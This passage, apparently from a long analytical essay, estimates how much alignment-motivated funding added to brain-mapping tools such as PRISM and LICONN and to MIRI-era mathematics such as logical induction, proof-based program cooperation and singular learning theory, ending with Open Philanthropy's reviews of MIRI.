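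The $30 million figure is the proposal's budget divided by five brains. The equipment alone costs $50 million, so a team that stopped after one brain would spend far more than $30 million. Schons elsewhere expects a first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions and later ones to cost tens of millions, assuming proofreading is basically automatic by then. The lowest forecasts also come from a small circle. Payne's source for "tens of millions" is a 2019 blog post by Marblestone, and his source for $10 million is a 2023 post by Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory worked on E11 Bio's pilot study.

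### Who else was paying

Several large funders wanted brain maps before E11 Bio existed, and none of them needed a reason connected with AI safety.

| Driver | Dates | Money | Result or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's part of the BRAIN Initiative | From 2013 | About $1.5 billion extra from Congress over ten years | Grants for many groups, including FlyWire |
| BRAIN CONNECTS, an NIH program | From 2023 | About $150 million over five years | A thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033 |
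| MICrONS, from the US intelligence research agency IARPA | 2016 to 2025 | About $100 million | A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with 120,000 neurons |
| HHMI Janelia | Since the 2000s | Its own endowment | The images behind FlyWire, and the male fly map |
| Google | Since the 2010s | Undisclosed | Tracing software, and the male fly map |
| Flourish, a US start-up | June 2026 | $500 million | AI models that use less power |

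In 2024, a consortium led from Princeton published FlyWire, the wiring diagram of a female fruit fly's brain. It was built from 21 million images taken by Davi Bock's laboratory, then at Janelia. Bock now wants to image smaller samples for researchers who lack access to the necessary microscopes, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Google and Janelia have since mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*, 2026).

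MICrONS is the closest precedent for the alignment argument, because IARPA also paid for a brain map to improve AI, though it wanted better machine learning rather than safer machines. The scientific ambition was older than IARPA's program, which began in 2016. The Allen Institute's *Attempting the impossible* traces the project back almost twenty years, to Clay Reid's laboratory at Harvard. Reid left Harvard for the institute in 2012 to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

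These records weaken two claims in the IFP proposal. The first is that the private sector is "unlikely to step in" because nobody can profit from an open map. Google has spent years helping to make open maps of flies, although it contributes software and computing more than microscopes. The second is that a dedicated, time-limited organization is "the only realistic path forward". Janelia and the Allen Institute have produced much of the best work in the field with full-time teams of engineers and scientists outside the tenure system. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues agree that mapping a whole mouse brain probably requires a central facility and $100 million to $1 billion, and neither institute has announced a facility on that scale.

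Flourish's influence on brain mapping is harder to judge. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired, reports that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money and Alphabet's investment arm some of the rest. The company says it wants to build AI that uses far less electricity, as the brain does. Investors will evidently pay for brain-inspired AI, and this round was more than three times the budget of the IFP proposal. But a company that builds models may not pay for maps, and if it does, it has strong reasons to keep them private. Flourish is therefore probably a weak driver of open brain maps.

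### PRISM and LICONN

Light microscopes cost much less than electron microscopes, but they blur together anything closer than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller than that. Expansion microscopy, which Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT published in 2015, gets around this limit by soaking the tissue in a gel that swells and expands the tissue with it. If the tissue grows sixteenfold in each direction, a light microscope can in principle separate details about 12 nanometres apart.

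LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) uses this method to trace every neuron in a block of tissue. Mojtaba Tavakoli, Julia Lyudchik and colleagues developed it in Johann Danzl's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, with help from Google, and describe it in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. They expanded mouse cortex about sixteenfold, stained its proteins to make all the cells visible, and used Google's software to trace the cells in a block of about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. They could follow the finest axons and also see where particular molecules were, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

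E11 Bio's PRISM combines expansion with a genetic technique that makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers give the neurons genes for small protein tags, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Staining shows which tags a neuron contains. With 18 tags, each present or absent, 2^18, or 262,144, combinations are possible.

The combinations act as barcodes when the software loses track of an axon. Suppose the trail breaks at a damaged spot and 100 fragments begin on the other side, only one of them correct. If each of the 18 tags is present half the time and the staining is perfect, the chance that any of the 99 wrong fragments has the same barcode is about 0.04%. The software can therefore join the pieces without a person checking them. A mouse brain has about 270 neurons for every possible barcode, but this matters little because neurons with the same barcode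 would rarely be close together.

Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) announced the full release in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*. Their pilot covered about 10 million cubic microns of the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Using the barcodes along with shape information made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons about eight times more accurate. A whole mouse brain is some 50,000 times larger than the pilot volume, and reaching it would take nearly five years at the tenfold yearly growth Payne planned. IFP's proposal calls the technology ready for a new organization to use on five brains. Zanichelli and colleagues call it "unproven at scale", which seems fairer.

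LICONN is both a substitute for part of PRISM and a component of it. According to Payne's roadmap, E11 Bio was integrating LICONN into its own platform, and Lyudchik is also an author of the PRISM preprint. The influence seems to have run from Austria to E11 Bio, since the LICONN preprint appeared in March 2024, nine months before E11 Bio announced PRISM. So cheap, dense mapping with light microscopes did not depend on E11 Bio. LICONN also works on tissue from animals that were not prepared in advance, whereas PRISM requires adding genes to neurons while the animal is alive. This requirement could be a difficulty for a project to map tree shrews and naked mole-rats.

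Only the barcodes are specific to PRISM, and even they had predecessors. Brainbow, a method that gives neurons random mixtures of fluorescent colours, dates from 2007. In 2018 other researchers used combinations of protein tags to label cells in genetic experiments. In 2020 Dawen Cai's laboratory at the University of Michigan, working with Boyden, combined Brainbow with expansion microscopy in mouse brain tissue, and a year later it published a version for flies in which each colour is either present or absent. Cai's group had most of the idea before E11 Bio existed, but it lacked a team of engineers to increase the number of tags, write software that reads them and package the result for others.

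### How much the barcodes save

Payne says that PRISM could make a mouse map at least 100 times cheaper, but most of that saving doesn't depend on barcodes, because of PATHFINDER, which Google released in May 2025. PATHFINDER was trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognize realistic neuron shapes, and it rejects joins that would produce implausible ones. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

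The table starts from Wellcome's figures as Payne presents them and adds one improvement at a time. The savings from light microscopes (90%) and from more efficient tracing software (90% to 99%) are Payne's own estimates.

| Method | Imaging | Tracing by software | Proofreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes, as in 2023 | $300 million | $800 million | $7 billion to $21 billion | $8 billion to $22 billion |
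| With PATHFINDER | $300 million | $800 million | $90 million to $260 million | $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion |
| With light microscopes and efficient tracing too | $30 million | $8 million to $80 million | $90 million to $260 million | $130 million to $370 million |
| With barcodes that end proofreading | $30 million | $8 million to $80 million | None | $40 million to $110 million |

On these figures, the barcodes cut the cost of the map by a factor of a little over three, and other people's work accounts for the rest of the drop. This may overstate the barcodes' contribution, because reading 18 tags in four colours takes five rounds of staining and imaging. If every round cost as much as the first, the four extra rounds would add $120 million.

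The calculation could also be unfair to PRISM because it assumes that PATHFINDER will do as well on a whole brain as it has on small blocks. The software has many more chances to make mistakes when it traces axons that cross the entire brain. If PATHFINDER cut proofreading only tenfold, the bill would be $700 million to $2.1 billion, and barcodes that eliminated proofreading would make the map about twenty times cheaper. PRISM is therefore valuable partly in case Google's approach fails. The first thing to check in judging how much PRISM matters is how much proofreading PATHFINDER leaves in the BRAIN CONNECTS data, which are meant to cover blocks of around ten cubic millimetres.

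### Who pays for E11 Bio, and why

E11 Bio's four supporters are Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation, and James Fickel, an investor. Fickel has the clearest link to alignment. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* had a lead author who worked for his Amaranth Foundation. But the foundation also funds research on ageing and on the brain generally, so he might well have supported E11 Bio even if he had no concern about AI. The Hearst Foundations mostly give to hospitals, universities and the arts, and the Schmidts have paid for a wide range of scientific tools.

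None of this shows how much each donor gave. If Fickel's share was small, E11 Bio would have had slightly fewer staff or started slightly later without its AI-safety money. If he provided most of the early money, the effect could be larger. It would help to ask all four donors whether they would have given the same amount if nobody had mentioned AI safety, and whether they had turned down a similar request from a university laboratory.

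The donors did secure some openness that a commercial rival might not have offered. Under the terms in E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology*, anyone may reuse the raw images and the processing software, but only academic and non-profit users can order the DNA that makes the barcodes. An AI company could study E11 Bio's maps, as Marblestone and Payne hope, but would need a separate agreement to make its own.

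### Fewer than 500 people

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They think the total is probably below 5,000 even if neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. In a community this small, they write, each person's "presence or absence can profoundly shape the field's trajectory". If that's right, a program that brings in a dozen or more people could achieve much that wouldn't have happened otherwise, whatever NIH and Google are doing.

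Zanichelli and colleagues say their estimate is a guess, and they have an interest in it. In the preface, they hope the report will attract new people. On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they disclose that one of them, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation. But even if the estimate is several times too low, the field is still small.

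The larger problem is that the number includes only people whose goal is emulation, while most of PRISM's rivals have other goals. Reid wanted to understand how the visual cortex works, and Bock wants to offer microscopy to all kinds of biologists. People like them, along with Google's engineers, produced nearly all of the fall in price so far. The argument from small numbers is stronger for work that only emulation requires, such as testing whether a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

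Because the field has so few people, each person E11 Bio hired from a rival also hurt other groups more. Payne's roadmap lists 16 staff besides himself and their earlier work. Johan Winnubst had traced neurons across whole mouse brains, and Arlo Sheridan had written efficient tracing software. Sven Truckenbrodt and Julia Michalska had both published on expansion microscopy or brain imaging with Danzl, whose group made LICONN. Danzl's group finished LICONN anyway, so the loss was apparently bearable. The gain is clearer for people from outside the field, such as Payne and Kathleen Leeper, who had worked on reading and barcoding DNA inside cells and might never have worked on brain maps without E11 Bio.

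The number of people is a reason to ask where each recruit came from, but it isn't evidence that a program made a difference. Dividing the credit among 500 people by Shapley value would give most of them very little.

### When public money shrinks

The baseline for brain mapping is changing, mostly because of cuts to NIH funding. The BRAIN Initiative's annual budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, and its ten-year allocation from Congress ended in September 2026. The government has also terminated large numbers of other NIH grants, leaving many neuroscience laboratories short of money. Rivals with less money take longer to build similar tools, so a privately funded tool may turn out to have sped up the field by more than it seemed to when it was released.

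Suppose others would produce a tool like PRISM at a combined rate of 0.3 a year, with half of that rate coming from American public grants and half from everyone else (Google, Janelia, the Austrian group). Over ten years, 32% of the tool's value is then additional. If cuts halve the contribution from public grants, the combined rate falls to 0.225 and the share rises to 40%. If they eliminate it, the share is 52%. The effect is moderate because private institutes and European laboratories would carry on.

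The cuts could raise the share and still shrink the benefit, because laboratories that lose their grants can't use a new mapping method. If the cuts also halved the number of laboratories able to use PRISM, its additional value over ten years would fall from 3.2 units to 2.0. The cuts would also give donors other uses for their money. Instead of giving E11 Bio $5 million in 2026, a foundation could rescue a good laboratory whose grant the government has just terminated, and that laboratory might need the money more. On the other hand, layoffs make it easier to hire skilled people without slowing other projects.

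Marblestone and Payne ask for public money, so the cuts affect their proposal differently. They want Congress to increase the National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget by $30 million a year, arguing that Congress never gave NSF its own share of BRAIN Initiative funding. If Congress instead told NSF to find the $30 million within a shrinking budget, the project would displace other science, probably including some neuroscience.

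### Would alignment researchers map different brains?

Even with borrowed tools, an alignment-motivated project could be additional if it collected data that nobody else would. So far the choice of tissue has followed the usual priorities of neuroscience. MICrONS mapped visual cortex, LICONN mapped a block from the part of the cortex that handles touch, and E11 Bio ran its pilot in the hippocampus. None covered the hypothalamus or brainstem, where Byrnes thinks the brain computes its innate drives. The hippocampus was a sensible place for a pilot, but E11 Bio's concern with AI safety evidently didn't determine what it mapped first.

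A map of a whole mouse brain would include the hypothalamus whoever paid for it, so in the mouse an alignment funder can mainly change the order, by having that region mapped first. It could do this cheaply, because the hypothalamus makes up only a few per cent of the brain, roughly the size of the blocks that BRAIN CONNECTS teams already aim to map. Drug companies may also want the region mapped, since the new obesity drugs act there, as Marblestone and Payne point out.

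Mapping the other species would make a bigger difference. Neuroscientists have studied prairie voles for decades to learn how animals form pair bonds, and would welcome a map. But far more laboratories work on mice, and the genetic tools for mice are better, so a funder with no interest in social instincts would almost certainly map several mice first, perhaps healthy and diseased ones. Such a funder might not map a tree shrew or a naked mole-rat for a very long time.

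The proposal's purpose doesn't fully explain even its choice of data. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody can yet work out from wiring alone how a circuit behaves, and they want activity recordings from the same animals whose brains are later mapped. Marblestone and Payne plan to label transmitters and cell types, but their milestones include no recordings. Someone trying to copy the vole's attachment to its partner would presumably want to know what the neurons involved do when the partner arrives.

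The project is scheduled to map the three less usual species in its fourth year and deliver its final data in the fifth. If the money arrived in 2027, it would finish in about 2032. Marblestone and Payne say that the world is still within a "critical window" for new approaches to alignment. If that window closes before 2032, the vole and mole-rat maps deserve little weight as safety research, and the case for them rests on medicine and basic biology.

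### Estimates

The main evidence for a short delay to PRISM is that Cai, Boyden and Danzl had closely related methods and their own laboratories. But none of them had assembled a full system by late 2025, seven years after the protein tags became available, which is the main evidence for a longer delay. E11 Bio may, however, have discouraged some attempts by working on PRISM in public from 2024. For the mouse map, NIH aims to have the necessary infrastructure by 2033, and such targets usually slip. The shares are again calculated from a constant arrival rate. The period is longer for maps than for tools because biologists still use the 1986 worm map.

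| Byproduct | What the baseline leaves out | Delay | Period | Additional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense mapping with light microscopes | E11 Bio | 0 to 6 months | 10 years | 0% to 5% |
| Open barcoding method like PRISM | E11 Bio | 2 to 6 years | 10 years | 20% to 49% |
| Open barcoding method like PRISM | Only the money given for AI safety | 0 to 1 year | 10 years | 0% to 10% |
| Open map of a whole mouse brain | The project proposed to Congress | 2 to 7 years | 20 years | 10% to 33% |
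| Open maps of the vole, tree shrew and naked mole-rat | The project proposed to Congress | 8 to 25 years | 20 years | 37% to 69% |

The last two rows assume that the project would deliver on time, which no team has done for a mammal. The barcoding rows assume that PRISM works on large volumes and that other laboratories adopt it. If the chance of both is about 30%, E11 Bio's expected additional contribution is 6% to 15% of what a successful barcoding method would be worth, and the part due to concern about AI safety is 0% to 3%. Those figures could rise considerably if PATHFINDER does badly on the first ten-cubic-millimetre blocks.

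## Results in logic, game theory and learning theory

Theorems cost far less to produce than brain maps. A few people with a whiteboard can prove one, so rivals' plans rarely show up in equipment budgets or job adverts. An assessor has to rely mostly on publication dates, reference lists and what became of the people involved. Alignment researchers have credited their field with a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, a way for programs to cooperate by reading each other's code, and the application to modern AI of a theory of learning developed in Japan.

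MIRI produced the work on probability and cooperation, as well as the HOL reflection paper. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* explains why a safety organization would want such theorems. MIRI prefers a mathematical definition of general intelligence to "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge", and it looks for settings where standard probability and decision theory fail.

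For those two results, the baseline leaves out MIRI and the donors who supported it because of AI, but keeps academic logic, game theory and computer science. Any published result with similar guarantees counts as a substitute. The period is ten years, as for the other mathematics.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows from any true statement of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of the premise, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would be certain of the digit without calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces awareness of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

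Their solution treats beliefs as prices in a market. Every statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds to the list of proven theorems. Programs called traders look for mispriced shares and bet accordingly. If the market keeps selling shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents after the proof appears, a trader can buy one a day and gain 50 cents a day forever.

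A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it can lose but no limit to what it can gain. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Setting the prices is difficult because they depend on the trades, which depend on the prices. One example is the statement "This statement's price today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy; otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. No price works if traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

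The algorithm has three parts:

1. **A market maker** sets prices that a given trader can't beat. Suppose the trader buys 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p. At 60 cents it buys nothing and can't profit. If it would buy at every price, the market maker charges $1, which is the most a share can ever pay. When the trader bets on many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm searches for approximate ones, allowing the trader to gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all time.
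2. **A budgeter** scales down a trader's bets so that it can never lose more than a fixed amount.
3. **A trading firm** combines every efficient trader into a single trader, giving smaller stakes to those later in the list. If any one of them could make unlimited money, so could the firm.

The market maker then sets prices so that the firm can never gain more than $1, which means no efficient trader can exploit the market.

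The market also learns patterns before anyone can prove them. Suppose a program generates true statements quickly, but the first takes one day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100 days, and so on. A trader could profit by buying these statements whenever they were cheap, so the market must eventually give the nth statement a high probability by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after verifying enough of them. Similarly, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the market learns to give each late digit a 10% chance of being a 7.

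Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others followed. They call the method "ultimately impractical". It runs extremely slowly, and nobody can calculate in advance how long it will take to learn a given pattern.

### Was anybody else close?

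A participant in the 2024 discussion of discoveries that nobody else was close to making judged this to be one of them. The easiest way to test this claim is to consider the problem, the method and their combination separately.

Other people had certainly worked on the problem. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities on logical statements to be consistent, and logical induction uses his definition. Hutter, Ng and colleagues built on Gaifman's work in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), which they first presented at a workshop in 2011. They wanted to build systems that reason automatically about uncertain knowledge. They made their own list of properties they wanted the probabilities to have, including learning from evidence and becoming confident in a general law after seeing enough examples of it, and proved that probabilities with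 all these properties exist.

However, no computer can calculate those probabilities, even approximately, as Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in a 2013 paper for MIRI. Logical induction therefore drops the requirement about general laws. Hutter and colleagues were real rivals on the problem, but they were working towards a different kind of answer. Without MIRI, it might also have taken longer for anyone to show that their approach could not lead to an algorithm.

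The method is much less original. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game in which a forecaster announces the probability of an event and a skeptic bets against that forecast. It shows that if the skeptic's bets change smoothly with the forecast, the forecaster can always choose a probability that stops the skeptic from making money. If the skeptic would bet nothing at some probability, the forecaster announces that probability. If the skeptic would bet on the event at every probability, the forecaster announces 100%, and if the skeptic would bet against it at every probability, the forecaster announces 0%. The market maker uses the same rule for a single statement.

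Vovk and colleagues even discuss an equivalent of the paradoxical statement about its own price: an event that happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The statistician Philip Dawid had imagined this event to show that no forecaster can be reliable on every sequence. Vovk and colleagues answer that an observer who can measure forecasts only with finite precision will never detect the failure. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise interpret their own rule as meaning that traders see prices only with finite precision.

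*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the computer scientist Leonid Levin with essentially introducing the trick and says two other groups rediscovered it. One rediscovery was the version for betting games, which *Predictions as statements and decisions* attributes to Akimichi Takemura in 2004.

*Logical Induction* cites neither Vovk nor Shafer. It describes its market as closely resembling a 2012 learning algorithm based on prediction markets, by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock. So MIRI may well have found the trick independently, which would be one more sign that somebody else could have found it.

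Nobody else seems to have combined the two. Vovk and colleagues needed forecasts of events whose outcomes soon become known. In a market in mathematical statements, some bets may never pay out, because the statements may never be proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues handled this by valuing each trader's shares in every situation consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents, and deduction then shows that at least one of the two is true. The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which statement is true.

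All the main inputs were in print by 2005, so people outside MIRI had 11 years to combine them. If the average rate at which outsiders would do so was 0.3 times a year, there was only a 4% chance that nobody would in that time, but at 0.06 times a year the chance was about even. The people who knew the betting method weren't especially interested in unproved theorems, and the logicians who were interested didn't use betting games, though a single conversation between the two groups could have changed that.

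A delay of **8 to 30 years** seems reasonable for the full result, so 57% to 85% of its value over ten years is additional. The lower end assumes that someone in Hutter's circle would have come across defensive forecasting after giving up on the uncomputable version. If the result is described more vaguely, as "a computable way to give mathematical statements probabilities that become consistent in the end", almost none of it is additional, because Demski had published such a method in 2012.

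Few people outside alignment have used the result. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at an academic conference on rationality and knowledge, so specialists had a chance to see it. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer wrote the most direct sequel, a 2023 theory of how an agent with limited computing power should choose between bets. Demski was at MIRI, and Oesterheld came to the subject through concern about advanced AI. Conitzer, an established computer scientist, is the closest of the three to an outside user, but he also runs a laboratory on cooperation between AI systems.

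### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In 1988 J. V. Howard considered what would happen if each player submitted a computer program that could read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else.

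The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. He showed that such programs can support a wide range of outcomes in which each player gets at least what they could have guaranteed alone. Neither he nor Howard was trying to make AI safe. Economists later studied similar agreements as contracts that refer to other contracts. Alignment therefore deserves no credit for the byproduct if it is described as "cooperation between programs that read each other's code."

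Matching text is fragile, however, because adding a blank line or renaming a variable in one program makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein and three others published a remedy that came out of a 2013 MIRI workshop. Their simplest program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

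Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots, A and B, cooperate even if their code is written differently. They do not wait for each other forever, although each needs a proof about what the other will do. The same theorem made it hard for MIRI's imagined AI to trust its successor.

1. Let C be the statement "A and B both cooperate".
2. Suppose that C is provable. Then there is a proof that B cooperates, so A finds it and cooperates. B cooperates for the same reason. So C is true.
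3. The logic in which the programs search for proofs is strong enough to follow step 2. It therefore proves "if C is provable, then C is true".
4. Löb's theorem says that when the logic proves a sentence of this form, it also proves C itself.
5. So a proof of C exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the logic proves only true statements. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, which a ruthless player would exploit. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

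| Opponent | Text-matching program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The same rule in different code | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| A program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

FairBot as described could search forever, since there are infinitely many possible proofs. In a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, limited the length of the proofs each program checks. Löb's theorem doesn't carry over automatically, because the five-step argument has to fit within the limit too. Critch proved a version of the theorem that keeps track of proof length and showed that the programs still cooperate if the limit is large enough.

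A defender can fairly credit the alignment program with the proof-based method, though the method had at least one close rival. In 2013 Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, who work on logic and multi-agent systems and had no connection with MIRI, published another answer to the weakness of matching text. They let a program's choice depend on how the other program would behave, borrowing a technique that engineers use to check software. Their approach doesn't use Löb's theorem, but it would probably have satisfied many people who wanted a less fragile kind of program equilibrium.

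Another substitute is much simpler than searching for proofs, but it wasn't developed independently of the alignment community. In 2019 Oesterheld described a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. If two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulations cooperates outright and that choice is copied all the way back. At 5%, this takes about 20 levels on average. Oesterheld knew MIRI's work and shared its concern about AI, so an assessor who leaves the whole alignment community out of the baseline should leave him out too.

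There is little practical demand for programs that prove theorems about one another. Since 2015 the Ethereum blockchain has run programs called smart contracts, whose compiled code anybody can read. Developers often need to know whether their contract should trust another, and Ethereum has an instruction that returns a fingerprint of another contract's code, which is Howard's text matching in commercial use. Developers who want something stronger tend to pay for an audit, and there is no sign of them asking for contracts that prove theorems about one another.

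Without MIRI, cooperation by proof between differently written programs might have arrived 3 to 12 years later, so 29% to 68% of its value over ten years is additional. Critch's version might have arrived 5 to 15 years later, which makes 43% to 73% of its value additional, because only someone who already cared about the unlimited version would have needed it. A leading logic journal published Critch's theorem, but that doesn't mean any logicians had been looking for it.

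### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, started publishing singular learning theory in the late 1990s, and his group developed it over the next two decades. He wrote textbooks on it in 2009 and 2018. Nobody in alignment was involved, so the mathematics is 0% additional. Whether alignment made a difference to its use on modern neural networks is a separate question.

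Neural networks violate the standard statistical assumption that different parameter settings give different predictions. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. Its predictions are perfect whenever a or b is zero, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines. Watanabe called such models singular.

The difference shows up in how many settings are nearly perfect. If a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and the error is a²b², about 5.6% of all settings have an error below 0.0001. In an ordinary model with error a² + b², only about 0.008% do. As the error limit ε shrinks, the share of settings below it shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is a number that Watanabe called the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the ordinary model and 1/2 for the tiny network. (The share for the tiny network also includes a slowly changing logarithm.)

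Watanabe showed that Bayesian statistics penalizes a model's complexity by about λ × ln(n), where n is the number of data points. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a singular model it can be much smaller. This may help explain why networks with millions of parameters can still predict unseen data well.

Statisticians adopted part of this work long before alignment researchers heard of it. WAIC, Watanabe's 2010 formula for estimating how well a model will predict new data, appears in standard Bayesian software and textbooks, and most people who use it have no interest in neural networks.

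Watanabe also had neural networks in mind from the start, and in 2005 he and Miki Aoyagi worked out λ exactly for a simple type of network. So other people had applied the theory to neural networks, but mostly to ones small enough to analyse by hand. In 2020 Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and colleagues, mainly at the University of Melbourne, argued that the theory was the right framework for deep learning in general. Concern about AI safety doesn't seem to have prompted that paper. Watanabe's own group has since studied deeper networks.

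Alignment researchers got involved in 2022 and 2023 because they thought sudden changes in the learning coefficient λ during training might reveal when a model acquires a new ability or goal. In 2023 some of them organized a conference on the subject and founded Timaeus, a research organization, to study it. That year, Edmund Lau, Zach Furman, George Wang, Murfet and Wei published a way to estimate λ near a network's trained parameters.

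The method makes small random changes to the parameters, with a penalty for moving far, and measures the average rise in error. The estimated coefficient is this rise multiplied by n/ln(n), where n is the number of data points. With a million data points, an average rise of 0.01 gives a coefficient of about 724. If the network has 100,000 parameters, the ordinary formula would give 50,000.

The estimator's ingredients already existed, since Watanabe had published a closely related estimate for whole models in 2013 and the sampling technique dates from 2011. Murfet and Wei already worked on the subject, and Lau was Murfet's student, so the group could probably have produced the estimator without alignment money, somewhat later. The main substitute is an older, cruder method that measures how flat the error surface is around a trained network by counting the directions in which it curves. In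 the tiny network example, this method fails where a and b are both zero, because the surface has no curvature in any direction there and the count implies a coefficient of 0 instead of 1/2.

A delay of **one to four years** seems fair for the estimator, which makes 20% to 57% of its value additional over the five-year period used for software. The alignment community has a stronger claim to the next step, using the estimates to follow what a language model learns and when. Timaeus and its collaborators have done much of this work, and AI companies can find out more easily whether a model has gained an ability by testing it. Without alignment interest, this application might have come **two to eight years** later, which makes 37% to 74% of its value additional. It is too early to say whether the estimates reveal anything about a model's goals.

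### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers judged

Experts have often already evaluated the program an assessor is studying, but their verdict does not by itself show whether the work would have happened anyway. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, examined MIRI unusually closely. It asked eight academics and four of its own technical advisors to help review five results that MIRI had chosen from the previous 18 months. A program officer also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda.

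Reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the output it had reviewed with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000 instead. Its advisors thought MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

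The HOL reflection paper was an exception, as a reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. That helps an assessor identify who might have produced the result without MIRI, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have wanted to. The graduate-student comparison suggests that many people could have done the other work, but a graduate student's supervisor might never have agreed to the topic. Fairly easy work can still be highly additional if nobody else thinks it is worth doing.

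Open Philanthropy briefly addressed additionality in its reasons for funding MIRI. It thought MIRI was "likely to draw less funding from traditional sources" than most other research it could support. It also expected that money for MIRI would increase the number of people working on AI safety without drawing many of them away from the leading AI laboratories, where it thought they would do more good. The technical reviews couldn't settle these questions about replacement funding and crowding out.

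In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's advisors were still sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

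The reviewer's praise is good evidence that logical induction was difficult and interesting, but it is no evidence that others were far from finding it, unless the reviewer had looked for competing work. Open Philanthropy gives no sign of that. If anything, praise from a leading researcher in another field makes it more likely that someone in that field would eventually have wanted the result.

Credit also depends on timing. MIRI had already presented logical induction to one of Open Philanthropy's program officers and one of its advisors during the 2016 review, so neither grant can have paid for the discovery. The paper acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, which had given MIRI a grant in 2015. Any results of Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million would have to come from MIRI's later work. MIRI kept much of that work private, and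 its success with logical induction turned out to be a poor guide to what the next grant would achieve. At the end of 2020, its director wrote that the main new line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

### After MIRI changed direction

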